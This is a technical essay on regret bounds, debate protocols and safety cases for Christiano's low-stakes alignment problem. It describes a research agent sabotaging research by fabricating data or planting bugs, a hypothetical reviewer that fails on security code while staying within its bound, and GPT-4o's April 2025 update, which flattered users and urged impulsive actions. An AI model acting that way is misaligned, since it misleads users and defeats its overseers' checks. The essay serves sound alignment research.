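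Slight staleness may do little harm. *DORA* (2026) reports that answers from the current model passed 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for answers from the previous version. The gap disappeared among equally difficult problems. Harder problems need longer answers, which are more likely to finish after an update and so count as stale. However, this comparison does not directly measure what a model learns from the answers. All of these experiments also used training problems with known solutions, whereas a deployed reviewer may wait months to learn whether its advice was good.

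### Regret bounds for preference fine-tuning

Developers often train language models on comparisons between responses. The model gives two or more responses to a prompt, a person picks the best, and the developers fit a reward model that predicts such choices. The next version of the language model gives response y a probability proportional to π₀(y)exp(λR(y)), where π₀ is the original model, R is the estimated reward, and λ sets the weight on the reward. The procedure is greedy because it uses the current reward estimate as if it were correct and adds no extra exploration.

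Several earlier papers prove that regret in this setting grows only as ln T. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) improves this to a constant bound that holds however long training continues. The result covers reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation, a variant that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

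The results differ partly because they define regret differently. The logarithmic results use KL-regularised regret, which measures expected reward minus a penalty for departing from π₀. Kang uses temperature-zero regret, which measures only whether the response with the highest estimated reward is the best one. Even if the ranking is right, a small error in the estimated rewards changes the response probabilities, and hence the KL-regularised regret. The remaining logarithmic growth must come from these small errors in the probabilities. Kang attributes it to the randomness of the trained policy, but the policy it is compared with is equally random.

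If users receive the random responses, the low-stakes argument depends on the total loss from those responses, which neither measure captures. Suppose two responses are equally likely under π₀, their rewards differ by 1, and λ = 1. Even with perfect estimates, the model gives the worse response 27% of the time. If a reward of 1 is worth 100 units, the loss over 10,000 decisions is about 269,000 units, although both kinds of regret are zero. Temperature-zero regret is the right measure for a company that deploys only the top-ranked response and collects its comparisons separately.

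Kang's proof needs several assumptions:

- Prompts are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- People choose according to a logit model, in which each response's chance of winning is proportional to the exponential of its true reward, and the true reward function is among the candidates that the developers fit.
- On almost every prompt, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed margin.
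- At every round, the developers find the reward function that fits all the data best, which for a neural network is itself a non-convex problem.

Greedy training then works because the model never stops exploring. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and λ = 1, every response keeps a probability within a factor of e², or about 7.4, of its original one, so comparisons still cover everything that π₀ could produce. Any reward function that ranks a wrong response first fits these data worse by at least a fixed amount. The chance of selecting such a function therefore falls exponentially with the number of rounds, as do the resulting losses, so their sum is finite.

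Kang's formula gives a constant more than 400 million times the largest possible loss on one prompt, assuming the same rewards and λ, two responses per prompt, and wrong reward functions that fit worse by at least 0.1 on data from π₀. For a deployment of 10,000 decisions, a bound this large guarantees nothing. In a simulation with six possible responses, cumulative regret levelled off after about 100 rounds, so the formula may greatly overestimate regret on easy problems. But the simulated learner drew one of the two responses in each comparison from π₀, so it explored more than the greedy procedure in the theorem.

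The constant bound is consistent with the √T lower bound for general convex losses because the lower bound depends on near-ties, which the fixed margin rules out. As the margin shrinks, the constant can grow without limit.

The assumption of a fixed prompt distribution matters more for alignment, because the low-stakes argument needs a guarantee that holds for whatever inputs arrive. When the code-review assistant moves to a new programming language, a reward function that fitted every earlier comparison could still rank the wrong recommendation first on each change. Kang's theorem does not cover how quickly new comparisons would correct it. If an adversary can choose the inputs and the results, it can recreate the coin-flip game, in which every method, including greedy training, has an expected regret of at least about 4,000 units over 10,000 reviews.

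## Comparison with a changing or modified aligned model

The regret bounds for gradient descent, Hedge and their bandit versions compare the system with one fixed model. Christiano's argument instead compares the deployed model at step t, M[t], with an aligned model of about the same ability, M*[t], which improves as training improves M[t]. Christiano acknowledges this mismatch but isn't worried by it. He expects similar methods to bound regret against the best transformed version of the deployed model, and he would also accept a bound against the most capable aligned model at the end of training. Letting the comparator change over time would address the mismatch more directly.

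### Dynamic regret and path length

Dynamic regret measures the system against a sequence of comparators, u₁ to u_T, with one for each decision:

Regret(u₁, …, u_T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(θₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(uₜ).

No algorithm can keep this small against every sequence, so the bounds depend on the path length P, the total distance that the comparator moves:

P = ‖u₂ − u₁‖ + ‖u₃ − u₂‖ + … + ‖u_T − u_{T−1}‖.

The proof for gradient descent needs only one change. When the comparator moves from uₜ to uₜ₊₁, its squared distance from the parameters can jump by at most 2D‖uₜ₊₁ − uₜ‖, where D is again the diameter of the parameter set. All the jumps together add at most 2DP, which gives

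Regret(u₁, …, u_T) ≤ (D² + 2DP)/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

With the usual step size, D/(G√T), this bound is G√T(D + P). Zinkevich's 2003 paper gave a bound of the same order, O(√T(1 + P)). Larger steps do better when the comparator moves a lot. *Proximal Online Gradient is Optimum for Dynamic Regret* (Zhao, Qiu and Liu, 2018) shows that a step size tuned to a known path length reduces the bound to O(√(T(1 + P))), and that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

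For the two review models, D = 1, and switching completely from A to B is a move of distance 1. The table uses constant factors of 1, ρ = 100 and T = 10,000.

| Path length (P) | ρ√T(1 + P) | ρ√(T(1 + P)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 14,100 |
| 10 | 110,000 | 33,200 |
| 100 | 1,010,000 (more than the total) | 100,500 |
| 1,000 | 10,010,000 | 316,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,010,000 | 1,000,050 (more than the total) |

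A comparator that switches completely a hundred times therefore raises the newer bound to about 100,000 units, a tenth of the total at stake, or to 142,000 with the exact constants. The older bound is already uninformative at that point, because it exceeds the total once P reaches about √T. The newer bound becomes uninformative only when P is of the same order as T, when the comparator switches completely every review or two.

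Suppose that B is better by 100 units per review for the first 100 reviews, A for the next 100, and so on. An assistant that starts with A and uses the usual step size of 0.0001 takes all 100 reviews to switch, and by then the other model is better. It loses 5,050 units in each stretch and 505,000 in total, which is its dynamic regret. Its ordinary regret is only 5,000, because A and B would each have lost 500,000. With the tuned step size of about 0.0014, it switches within eight reviews and loses about 40,000 units in total.

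An aligned model that improves steadily is a much easier comparator. If it moves from A to B in 10,000 small steps and never turns back, P is only 1. In a network with many parameters, the path could wind and be much longer. Path length also measures how far the parameters move rather than how much the model's ability changes. For example, swapping two internal units of a network, together with their connections, moves the parameters without changing the network's behaviour.

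Developers rarely know the path length P in advance. Ader, the method in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018), works without it by running several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the one before, and giving more weight to the copies that have done best. For 10,000 reviews, Ader needs eight copies. With P = 100, its regret bound is about 227,000 units, 1.6 times as large as it would be if P were known. Ader averages the copies' parameters, which relies on the losses being convex.

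More recent work has turned the problem back into one with a fixed comparator. *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* describes one such reduction in its 2026 survey of earlier results. The reduction treats the whole sequence of comparators as a single point in a larger space of functions, where dynamic regret becomes ordinary regret.

Comparing the learner with the best possible choice for each decision, as some researchers do, sets too strict a standard. In the coin-flip game, a comparator chosen with knowledge of every flip loses nothing, while any learner has an expected loss of 500,000 units. Zhang and colleagues point out that when losses are independent draws from one distribution, the best choice for each draw varies by chance, so tracking it leads to overfitting. An aligned model cannot foresee chance outcomes either, and the sequence M*[t] should move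 far less than the sequence of best choices.

### Regret against transformed versions of the system

Christiano's first suggestion uses the fact that M*[t] is related to M[t]. Suppose that one rule φ turns each deployed model into its aligned counterpart. The comparator then changes whenever the deployed model does, but the rule stays the same. For a set Φ of such rules, transformation regret or Φ-regret is

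Σₜ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min over φ in Φ of Σₜ ℓₜ(φ(θₜ)).

If Φ contains only constant rules, which replace every model with the same fixed one, this is ordinary regret. If Φ contains every possible rule, it is swap regret.

Mistakes can show up in swap regret even when ordinary regret is negative. Suppose that the assistant can approve a change, ask for a correction or ask for more tests, and that each wrong response loses 100 units. It correctly approves 5,000 changes and correctly asks for 4,000 corrections, but it asks for tests on 1,000 changes that needed a correction, so it loses 100,000 units. Giving the same response every time would have lost at least 500,000 units, so ordinary regret is −400,000. Asking for a correction wherever the assistant asked for tests would have saved 100,000 units, so swap regret is 100,000.

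The standard algorithm for Φ-regret comes from Geoffrey Gordon, Amy Greenwald and Casey Marks. The learner keeps a weight on each transformation, as Hedge does on each model, and uses the weights to average the transformations into one. It then plays a fixed point, which the averaged transformation leaves unchanged. If losses are linear, the loss at that point equals the weighted average of the losses at the points to which the individual transformations move it. Regret against the transformations therefore equals Hedge's regret over them. For 1,000 transformations of the output probabilities, the bound is 18,600 units, the same as for 1,000 models.

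### The nearest aligned model

*Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary online gradient descent has regret of at most DG√T against all "proximal" transformations at once. These include moving to the nearest point of any fixed closed set. If S is the set of parameters that give an aligned model, the comparator at each step can be the aligned model nearest to the deployed one. S need not be convex, and the developers need not know what it contains.

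The proof follows the distance to the set S instead of the distance to one point. Let pₜ be the point of S nearest to θₜ. After the next gradient step, the nearest point may be a different one, but it cannot be further away than pₜ is. So

dist(θₜ₊₁, S)² ≤ ‖θₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖² ≤ dist(θₜ, S)² − 2η⟨gₜ, θₜ − pₜ⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖².

The squared distances telescope as before, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The bound does not depend on path length, even if the nearest aligned model jumps from one side of the parameter set to the other. For the two review models, the bound is still 10,000 units.

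This is close to what Christiano needs, since the aligned model nearest to a weak model may well be about as weak. But the nearest point of S could instead be a reviewer that harmlessly asks for a correction on every change, and low regret against that reviewer would be of little use. The company could restrict S to capable models, but early in training these may be far more capable than the deployed one. The losses must also be convex, although S need not be.

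### Larger families of transformations

Cai and colleagues show that a proximal transformation never reverses the direction between two points, and their result does not cover transformations such as rotations of the parameters. The family of all linear transformations includes rotations. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithm for that family on general convex sets. The problem was difficult because no efficient procedure can always tell whether a linear transformation keeps every allowed point inside the set. Their algorithm checks only whether the transformation has a fixed point in the set.

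Its regret grew at least as fast as d⁴√T, where d is the number of parameters. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to d√T and proves that no algorithm can do better in general once T is of order d⁴ or more. The method needs a preparatory step that may be slow. With the constants set to 1, the bound for the code-review assistant is 100,000 units with ten parameters and the whole 1,000,000 with a hundred.

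Non-linear transformations are harder to handle because their fixed points can be difficult to find. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by choosing at random from the list x, φ(x), φ(φ(x)) and so on. Applying φ to every item shifts the list by one place, so the average changes only because the first item drops out and a new one joins at the end. This gives efficient algorithms for any family of transformations that k numbers can describe, such as polynomials of low degree, and the number of decisions needed grows as a power of k. With a billion parameters, k is about 10¹⁸ for the linear transformations alone.

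Allowing every transformation makes the problem much worse. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023) show in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* how to convert any learner with low ordinary regret into one with low swap regret, even if it chooses among infinitely many options. They give the parameters of a neural network as an example. If the original learner reaches average regret ε after M decisions, the new one reaches average swap regret ε + 1/n after Mⁿ decisions, for any whole number n. For all networks of one design with a billion 16-bit parameters, Hedge would be infeasible to run, but in principle it would reach average regret of 10% of ρ after 5.5 × 10¹¹ decisions. The converted learner is guaranteed to reach average swap regret of 20% of ρ only after about 10¹¹⁷ decisions.

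Better algorithms cannot remove the exponential growth. In *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues prove that in large games with many successive moves, reaching an average swap regret of ε can take a number of rounds exponential in ε^(−1/6). *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) gives a similar lower bound for tree-form decision problems, and *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) extends the result to bandit feedback. These results concern very small ε. At ε = 1%, ε^(−1/6) is only about 2.2, so the lower bounds are far below the 10¹¹⁷ decisions of the known method.

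Regret can grow more slowly when the other participants are learners too. In *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, Pollatos and Marchesi (2026) obtain regret of order T^(1/3) against linear transformations, and of order ln T in a large class of games, provided that every player follows their algorithm. These bounds do not apply to the assistant, because the programmers who submit code to it do not follow that algorithm.

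Christiano was therefore right to expect "similar methods" for convex losses, if a simple rule turns the deployed model into the aligned one. The theory again does not cover neural networks. In *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024), gradient descent handles only local modifications of a strategy when utilities are not concave, and only under some conditions.

### The most capable aligned model as a fixed target

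Christiano also suggests measuring regret against the single most capable aligned model at the end of training. The ordinary bound and the telescoping identity then apply. He expects this guarantee to be somewhat harder to achieve.

Suppose the aligned counterpart of the first deployed model loses 20 units per review more than the final aligned model, and this gap closes steadily over the 10,000 reviews. The changing comparator then loses a total of 100,000 units more than the final aligned model. To stay within 10,000 units of the final aligned model, the assistant would have to beat its own aligned counterparts by 90,000 units.

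For convex losses this is consistent, since gradient descent would have reached the final model's level of performance early. The guarantee makes less sense if the assistant improves because the company replaces its network with larger ones. The final model then lies outside the set of parameters that training could reach at the start, so no amount of early data would have produced it.

### The predictor that earns credit

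Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control* describes another weakness of a fixed comparator. A system might provably predict as well as any human over a long sequence and also predict some trivial detail far better than people can. Each success on the detail gains it a point over the human comparator, which offsets one completely wrong prediction when the answer matters. If the trivial details outnumber the important predictions, the system can get every important one wrong and still satisfy the guarantee.

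In the code-review case, suppose the training score also rewards the assistant for guessing how each programmer likes comments to be worded. On each of 9,000 routine reviews, this lets it score 10 units more than an experienced engineer would. On each of the 1,000 reviews of security code, it gives the worst possible recommendation and scores 100 units less than the engineer. Its total regret against the engineer is 100,000 − 90,000 = 10,000 units, which the bound allows.

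If the score measured real value, the company would be only slightly worse off than with the engineer. The harm arises because the score rewards something nobody cares about. But the assistant is doing badly even by that score, because the assistant and the engineer working together could easily score higher.

Christiano addresses this by adding simple modifications of the system to the comparison class, such as every strategy a human could carry out while consulting it. One such strategy is to follow the engineer on security code and the assistant on everything else. This strategy keeps the 90,000 units from routine reviews and avoids the 100,000 lost on security code, so the assistant's regret against it is 100,000. A regret bound of 10,000 against this strategy rules out failing on all 1,000 security reviews, though the assistant could still fail completely on at most 100 of them.

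This is a form of transformation regret in which the rules change the system's outputs rather than its parameters. The fixed-point method can include 1,000 such rules, each with its own definition of important code, and the bound is then 18,600 units. However, the company would need the engineer's recommendation on every change that a rule might hand over, and someone must think of a rule that separates the important decisions from the rest. Christiano calls the approach "unsatisfying" because it takes extra machinery to exclude behaviour that would be very unnatural anyway.

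### Some model in the class must do well

A regret bound guarantees little if every model in the comparison class does badly, as in the earlier case of a programming language that none of them can review. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised this problem in an exchange with Christiano. He argued that people care about absolute performance, so a regret bound also needs an account of how well the best model in the class performs.

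A larger class usually contains a better model but raises the regret bound. Suppose the best of 1,000 candidate reviewers loses 20 units per review and the best of a million loses 15. With Hedge, the company can guarantee a total loss of at most 218,600 units with the smaller class and 176,300 with the larger one, so the larger class gives the better guarantee here. But the class of all networks with a billion parameters, which may contain an excellent reviewer, has a regret bound far above the total at stake.

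Christiano agrees that someone must argue that a good model exists. He requires a single model that does well on average over the whole sequence of inputs that actually arrive, even if the task changes along the way. This is roughly what he means by calling a task "not too hard" for a system. He does not require the model to do well on all possible inputs, and he doubts any system will learn one that does.

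He would support the claim in two ways. Some of the required tasks do not get harder as AI systems become more sophisticated, so developers can test in advance whether their models can do them. For the other tasks, he would assume that the system is capable enough to do something important in the world, then try to show that doing it safely is no harder, or adds only tasks that developers have already tested.

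For the code-review assistant, the company could check directly whether its models recognise common faults. It would then have to argue that a network that can write a complex change can also explain its risks to a reviewer. The regret bound does not support that argument. Christiano also proposes a less demanding comparator, the best model that training can find, but a company would still have to show that this model is good enough. Dai also objected that the failures a bound permits may all occur together, which matters most when a few decisions can do lasting harm.

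## Errors in the objective and their use in a safety case

The regret bounds assume that the company measures utility correctly, at least on average. In practice, its engineers will misjudge some reviews. Random errors average out over many decisions, but a systematic error can cause a loss on every decision throughout training. The regret bound for an imperfect objective therefore needs a second term, which grows in proportion to T.

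### Random and systematic error

Suppose the engineers' estimate of the difference between the two review models is equally likely to be 50 units too high or 50 units too low after each review. The gradient is still right on average, so the proof works as it did for gradients estimated from a single output. Only G changes, from 100 to √(100² + 50²), or about 112, which raises the regret bound from 10,000 to about 11,200 units.

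Now suppose the measured gradient has an average of gₜ + bₜ, where gₜ is the true gradient and bₜ is a bias. Gradient descent limits the sum of ⟨gₜ + bₜ, θₜ − u⟩, but the convexity line needs the sum of ⟨gₜ, θₜ − u⟩. At each step, the two differ by at most D‖bₜ‖, where D is the diameter of the parameter set. The expected regret is therefore at most

DG√T + D Σₜ ‖bₜ‖,

where G now limits the measured gradients. Cutkosky and Busa-Fekete (2018), in *Distributed Stochastic Optimization via Adaptive SGD*, prove a version of this result for an algorithm whose bias comes from estimating a full gradient from a limited batch of data. If the bias has a constant size, the second term is proportional to T.

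The linear term is a worst case. Suppose again that B is better than A by 20 units on every review and the assistant starts with A, but the engineers overrate A by 10 units. B still scores 10 units higher. With a step size of 0.0001, the assistant switches fully after 1,000 reviews instead of 500 and loses 10,010 units instead of 5,010. Its regret then stops growing. If the engineers overrate A by 30 units, A scores higher, so the assistant never switches and loses 200,000 units over 10,000 reviews. Overrating both models equally has no effect, because training depends only on the difference between their scores.

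The loss itself can also be wrong. Hu, Prashanth and colleagues (2016), in *(Bandit) Convex Optimization with Biased Noisy Gradient Oracles*, distinguish a biased gradient of the true loss from an unbiased gradient of a slightly wrong loss. If the measured loss is always within c units of the true one, the error adds at most 2cT to the regret over T decisions, because on each decision the deployed model may look c units better than it is and the comparator c units worse. With c = 0.5, that is 10,000 units over 10,000 reviews. The bound requires the error to be small at every parameter setting that matters, not just on average.

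### When the error term takes over

Buhl and colleagues include the linear term in their safety case, where they suggest a regret bound of

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

Here ε′ is the fraction of cases in which the system still makes mistakes after successful training, and each mistake loses at most ρ. The table uses constant factors of 1, with ρ = 100, k = 1 and ε′ = 1%.

| Decisions (T) | Learning term, ρk√T | Error term, ρε′T | Sum as a share of the total at stake |
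|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1.01% |

The two terms are equal when T = (k/ε′)², which is 10,000 decisions for k = 1 and 4 million for k = 20. Beyond that point, further training on the same objective reduces the bound's share of the total very little. Christiano's observation that the gap eventually becomes small relative to the total holds only for a perfect objective. With an imperfect one, the bound's share approaches ε′, and the company can lower that limit only by improving the objective.

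### Why a reward model can be accurate and still mislead

Human scores are expensive, so developers usually optimise the predictions of a reward model or an AI judge instead. Optimisation favours the outputs that the predictor overrates, so an error that is small on average can still cause large regret. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as a decision problem in which the model of the reward is wrong.

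*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple example that also applies to code review. Suppose the untrained assistant gives a bad review 1% of the time, and a bad review loses 100 units relative to a good one. The AI judge wrongly scores each bad review 100 units above a good one. On average, the judge overrates the untrained assistant's reviews by only 2 units. The company then trains the assistant with the preference fine-tuning formula, π₀(y)exp(λR(y)), where R is the judge's score in hundreds of units. At λ = 10, the share of bad reviews rises from 1% to 99.6%.

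The paper proves a general bound for this kind of training:

Regret ≤ (λ/2) × C × V.

V is the variance of the judge's error over the outputs that people have labelled, after the developers have used those labels to correct the judge. The coverage factor, C, measures how much more probable an output can be under the trained model, the ideal model or any model on a path between them than it was among the labelled outputs. Regret here covers a single round of training and includes the penalty for departing from the original model. The theorem assumes that training reaches exactly the distribution in the formula and that people could have been shown any output the original model can produce.

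If people label the untrained assistant's reviews and the judge stays uncorrected, V is only 0.04, but C is almost 100. The resulting bound is loose, at about 14 times the actual regret, but it correctly shows the problem, which is that people labelled too few of the outputs that training later made common.

The proposed remedy, envelope sampling, selects outputs for labelling from a distribution that covers every model that training might plausibly produce. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of bad review and each label corrects the judge on only one kind. By the paper's formulas, even with 186,000 labels on the untrained assistant's reviews, there would be a 95% chance that at least 73% of the trained assistant's reviews are bad. About 20,000 labels on reviews drawn from the envelope would give a 95% chance that bad reviews are extremely rare. The method assumes that the true reward lies within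 a chosen distance of the judge's score, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge developers typically cannot verify.

The same problem arises without further training if a system generates N answers and gives the user the one with the highest predicted reward. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the reward model scores the selected answer above a single ordinary answer with probability N/(N + 1). According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √N for a given error in the reward model. Raising N from 100 to 10,000 therefore increases the win rate from 99% to 99.99% and multiplies the lower bound on worst-case regret by ten.

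Online training can correct part of the error. Once the code-review assistant starts giving reviews that the judge overrates, those reviews become common in its output, so the engineers' next labels will cover them. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe such repeated labelling as the usual but expensive defence. However, the theorem assumes that human labels are correct. If the engineers also overrate the bad reviews, new labels will not correct the judge.

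### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a problem of this kind with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

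OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. With that many users, random errors in the ratings average out, but a shared preference for agreement remains in the average.

Before the update's release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so it could share the signal's bias.

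OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was quick, but it depended on staff who judged the model by a standard other than the new reward. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

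This case does not show how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment. The update was a single release, whereas Christiano's argument is about continuous retraining. But continuous retraining on the same mixture of rewards would have kept favouring agreeable answers.

### A research agent trained by debate

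Human feedback becomes harder to trust when a system's work is too complex for people to evaluate. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges the result. The debaters break the question into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can settle. A dispute about a large software change, for example, might end with the judge checking which version of a library the company uses.

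Buhl and colleagues apply this idea to the offline research agent in their safety case. They want to show that the agent will not sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. Each task would take a person 5 to 15 days, and the agent returns something like a research paper after running for, say, 12 hours. The company trains the agent through debate before and during deployment. The debaters argue over every action, for example whether it is the right next step, and the company retrains the agent after every k steps. The safety case depends on four claims.

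| Claim | What researchers have proved | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could gain much by changing its policy | Efficient methods find equilibria in simpler games that fit in a table | Gradient descent finds such an equilibrium for neural networks |
| 2. At that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A theorem for one debate protocol, under conditions | The conditions hold, and human judges have little systematic bias |
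| 3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε | A regret bound for convex losses | Online training works similarly for neural networks |
| 4. The company can tolerate that error rate | A calculation, once the error rate and Z are known | Serious harm takes at least Z bad actions |

The first claim also assumes that training tries the behaviours that would earn a high reward.

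### What the debate theorems guarantee

The protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind when they wrote the safety case was still unpublished. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) later presented it with proofs. The protocol addresses obfuscated arguments, in which a debater hides a false step that neither side can find. For example, a dishonest debater might argue that a very large number is prime by dividing the smaller numbers into intervals and claiming that none contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that the number is not prime, but finding an interval that contains a factor could require more computation than either has. The honest debater would then lose in earlier recursive protocols.

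In the new protocol, one debater, the prover, supplies the subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only gives each a probability of being true. To win a reward, the prover must choose a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of 100 intervals contains a factor and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each claim that an interval contains no factor a 99% chance of being true, and the prover has little to gain from disputing any of them.

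The proof uses online gradient descent to construct the estimator's probabilities, with losses that measure how well the prover can distinguish them from the truth. These losses are convex in the probabilities, so this part of the argument has a regret bound of the kind Christiano needs. A neural network will not necessarily learn the same strategy. The estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims.

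The honest prover needs stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. An argument is s-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most sx whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most x. For example, if two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, the claim that a majority do is 4-stable. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of them found and fixed the error.

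At equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. The developers choose the tolerance ε, which is separate from the limit in the third claim. The theorem requires that the prover can answer its own subclaims and that its arguments are s-stable. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/s^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of debate levels. Training must also come within ε/s^(d+1) of equilibrium. With s = 4, five levels and a target error rate of 1%, the allowed fraction is about one in two million. The requirement is this strict because a correct first answer earns only 1/4,096 of the largest reward available in the final round.

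*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that removes some weaknesses of this one. The second debater may either win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, or select one subclaim at random for further debate. If the first debater is lying, a suitable random choice finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/s. Suppose only half of the published studies support a claim, but a debater says that two-thirds do. At least a quarter of the studies the debater counts as supportive do not support the claim, so checking one of them at random catches the lie with probability at least 1/4.

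With five levels and s = 4, a single debate has at least a 1/1,024 chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check. About 3,070 repetitions raise the probability of catching the lie to 95%. That is a lot of debates, but a full check of a five-level argument with 99 subclaims at each step would cover about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

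The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average over questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in the earlier protocol the estimator's winning strategy could depend on the prover's. This should make training easier, though the new protocol still handles only sufficiently stable arguments.

Both papers treat the human judge as an oracle, whose answers the proof takes as given. Such a proof can show that debate reproduces what people would conclude from a much longer examination, but not that their conclusion is true. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by judges to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. They propose testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where the right answer is known, but note that the results may not carry over to other questions. If the protocol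 has an error rate of 1% and judges are systematically wrong on another 1% of cases, the error term for 10,000 decisions rises from 10,000 to 20,000 units.

### How many bad actions can cause serious harm

The fourth claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. For sabotage, bad actions might include fabricating data, running misleading experiments or planting a bug in the code. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run, an average of 1% of them are bad, and it needs at least 30 bad actions (Z = 30) to produce a convincing false paper. It takes 10 bad actions on average, and if they occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million.

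Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much damage as possible, as if the agent cheated wherever the judges could not catch it. Their calculation therefore requires a limit on errors within each run. A regret bound limits only the average over many runs, and an average error rate of 1% would allow the agent to act correctly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth.

Resetting the datacentre between runs is meant to stop errors from building up. But copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, and online training could make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues would estimate Z by studying possible attacks, which gives evidence but not proof.

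A further proposed safeguard is to train a version of the model to check the finished paper, debate the paper several times, and use the paper only if it passes every debate. If a single debate misses a flaw with probability 10%, five independent debates all miss it with probability 1 in 100,000. But a paper that exploits a bias shared by all the judges could pass all five.

### Is the low-stakes problem already solved?

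Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". They regard it as a guide to research and think better debate protocols, evidence about human judges and guarantees about training could make it much stronger. The newer debate protocols provide some of these improvements, mainly for the second claim.

One reviewer of Christiano's post is much more optimistic, and thinks that existing techniques are enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved and that finding a good objective is therefore mostly solved too. The reviewer does not name the techniques, and expects nothing close to a formal proof because of edge cases. Part of the disagreement is about standards, since a method can work well in most deployments without supporting a safety case. But the GPT-4o update is evidence against declaring the problem solved even in practice, because a leading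 developer chose a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour and its routine tests did not prevent the release.

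## How nearly neural network training behaves as if convex

Christiano accepts that his proof does not cover neural networks, but he expects a similar bound to hold for them. His reasons concern the comparator, not the shape of the loss. Since then, researchers have measured how closely real training runs follow the convex theory, with mixed results.

### The best learnable model

Christiano argues that if SGD fails to find the best parameters, this hurts the aligned model as well as the unaligned one. He therefore wants a regret bound against the "best learnable model", the best one that training can find. He calls the argument for such a bound heuristic but thinks it is valid. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why the aligned model M* is not much harder to find than the unaligned model M. He thinks this explanation is basically what a regret bound against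 M* requires.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, summarised the point for the Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that gradient descent has no guarantees on non-convex problems, but that any failures will probably affect aligned and unaligned models equally.

The strength of the argument depends on what "learnable" means. In the earlier softmax example, the right recommendation starts with a probability of one in a million, and the assistant needs about a million reviews to learn it. If a model counts as learnable only when training finds it within the deployment's 10,000 reviews, the best learnable model is roughly the one the company already has. Regret is then close to zero by definition, although the assistant loses almost all of the 1,000,000 units at stake. If the definition instead allows ten million reviews, the best learnable model gives the right recommendation, and regret is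 almost 1,000,000 units.

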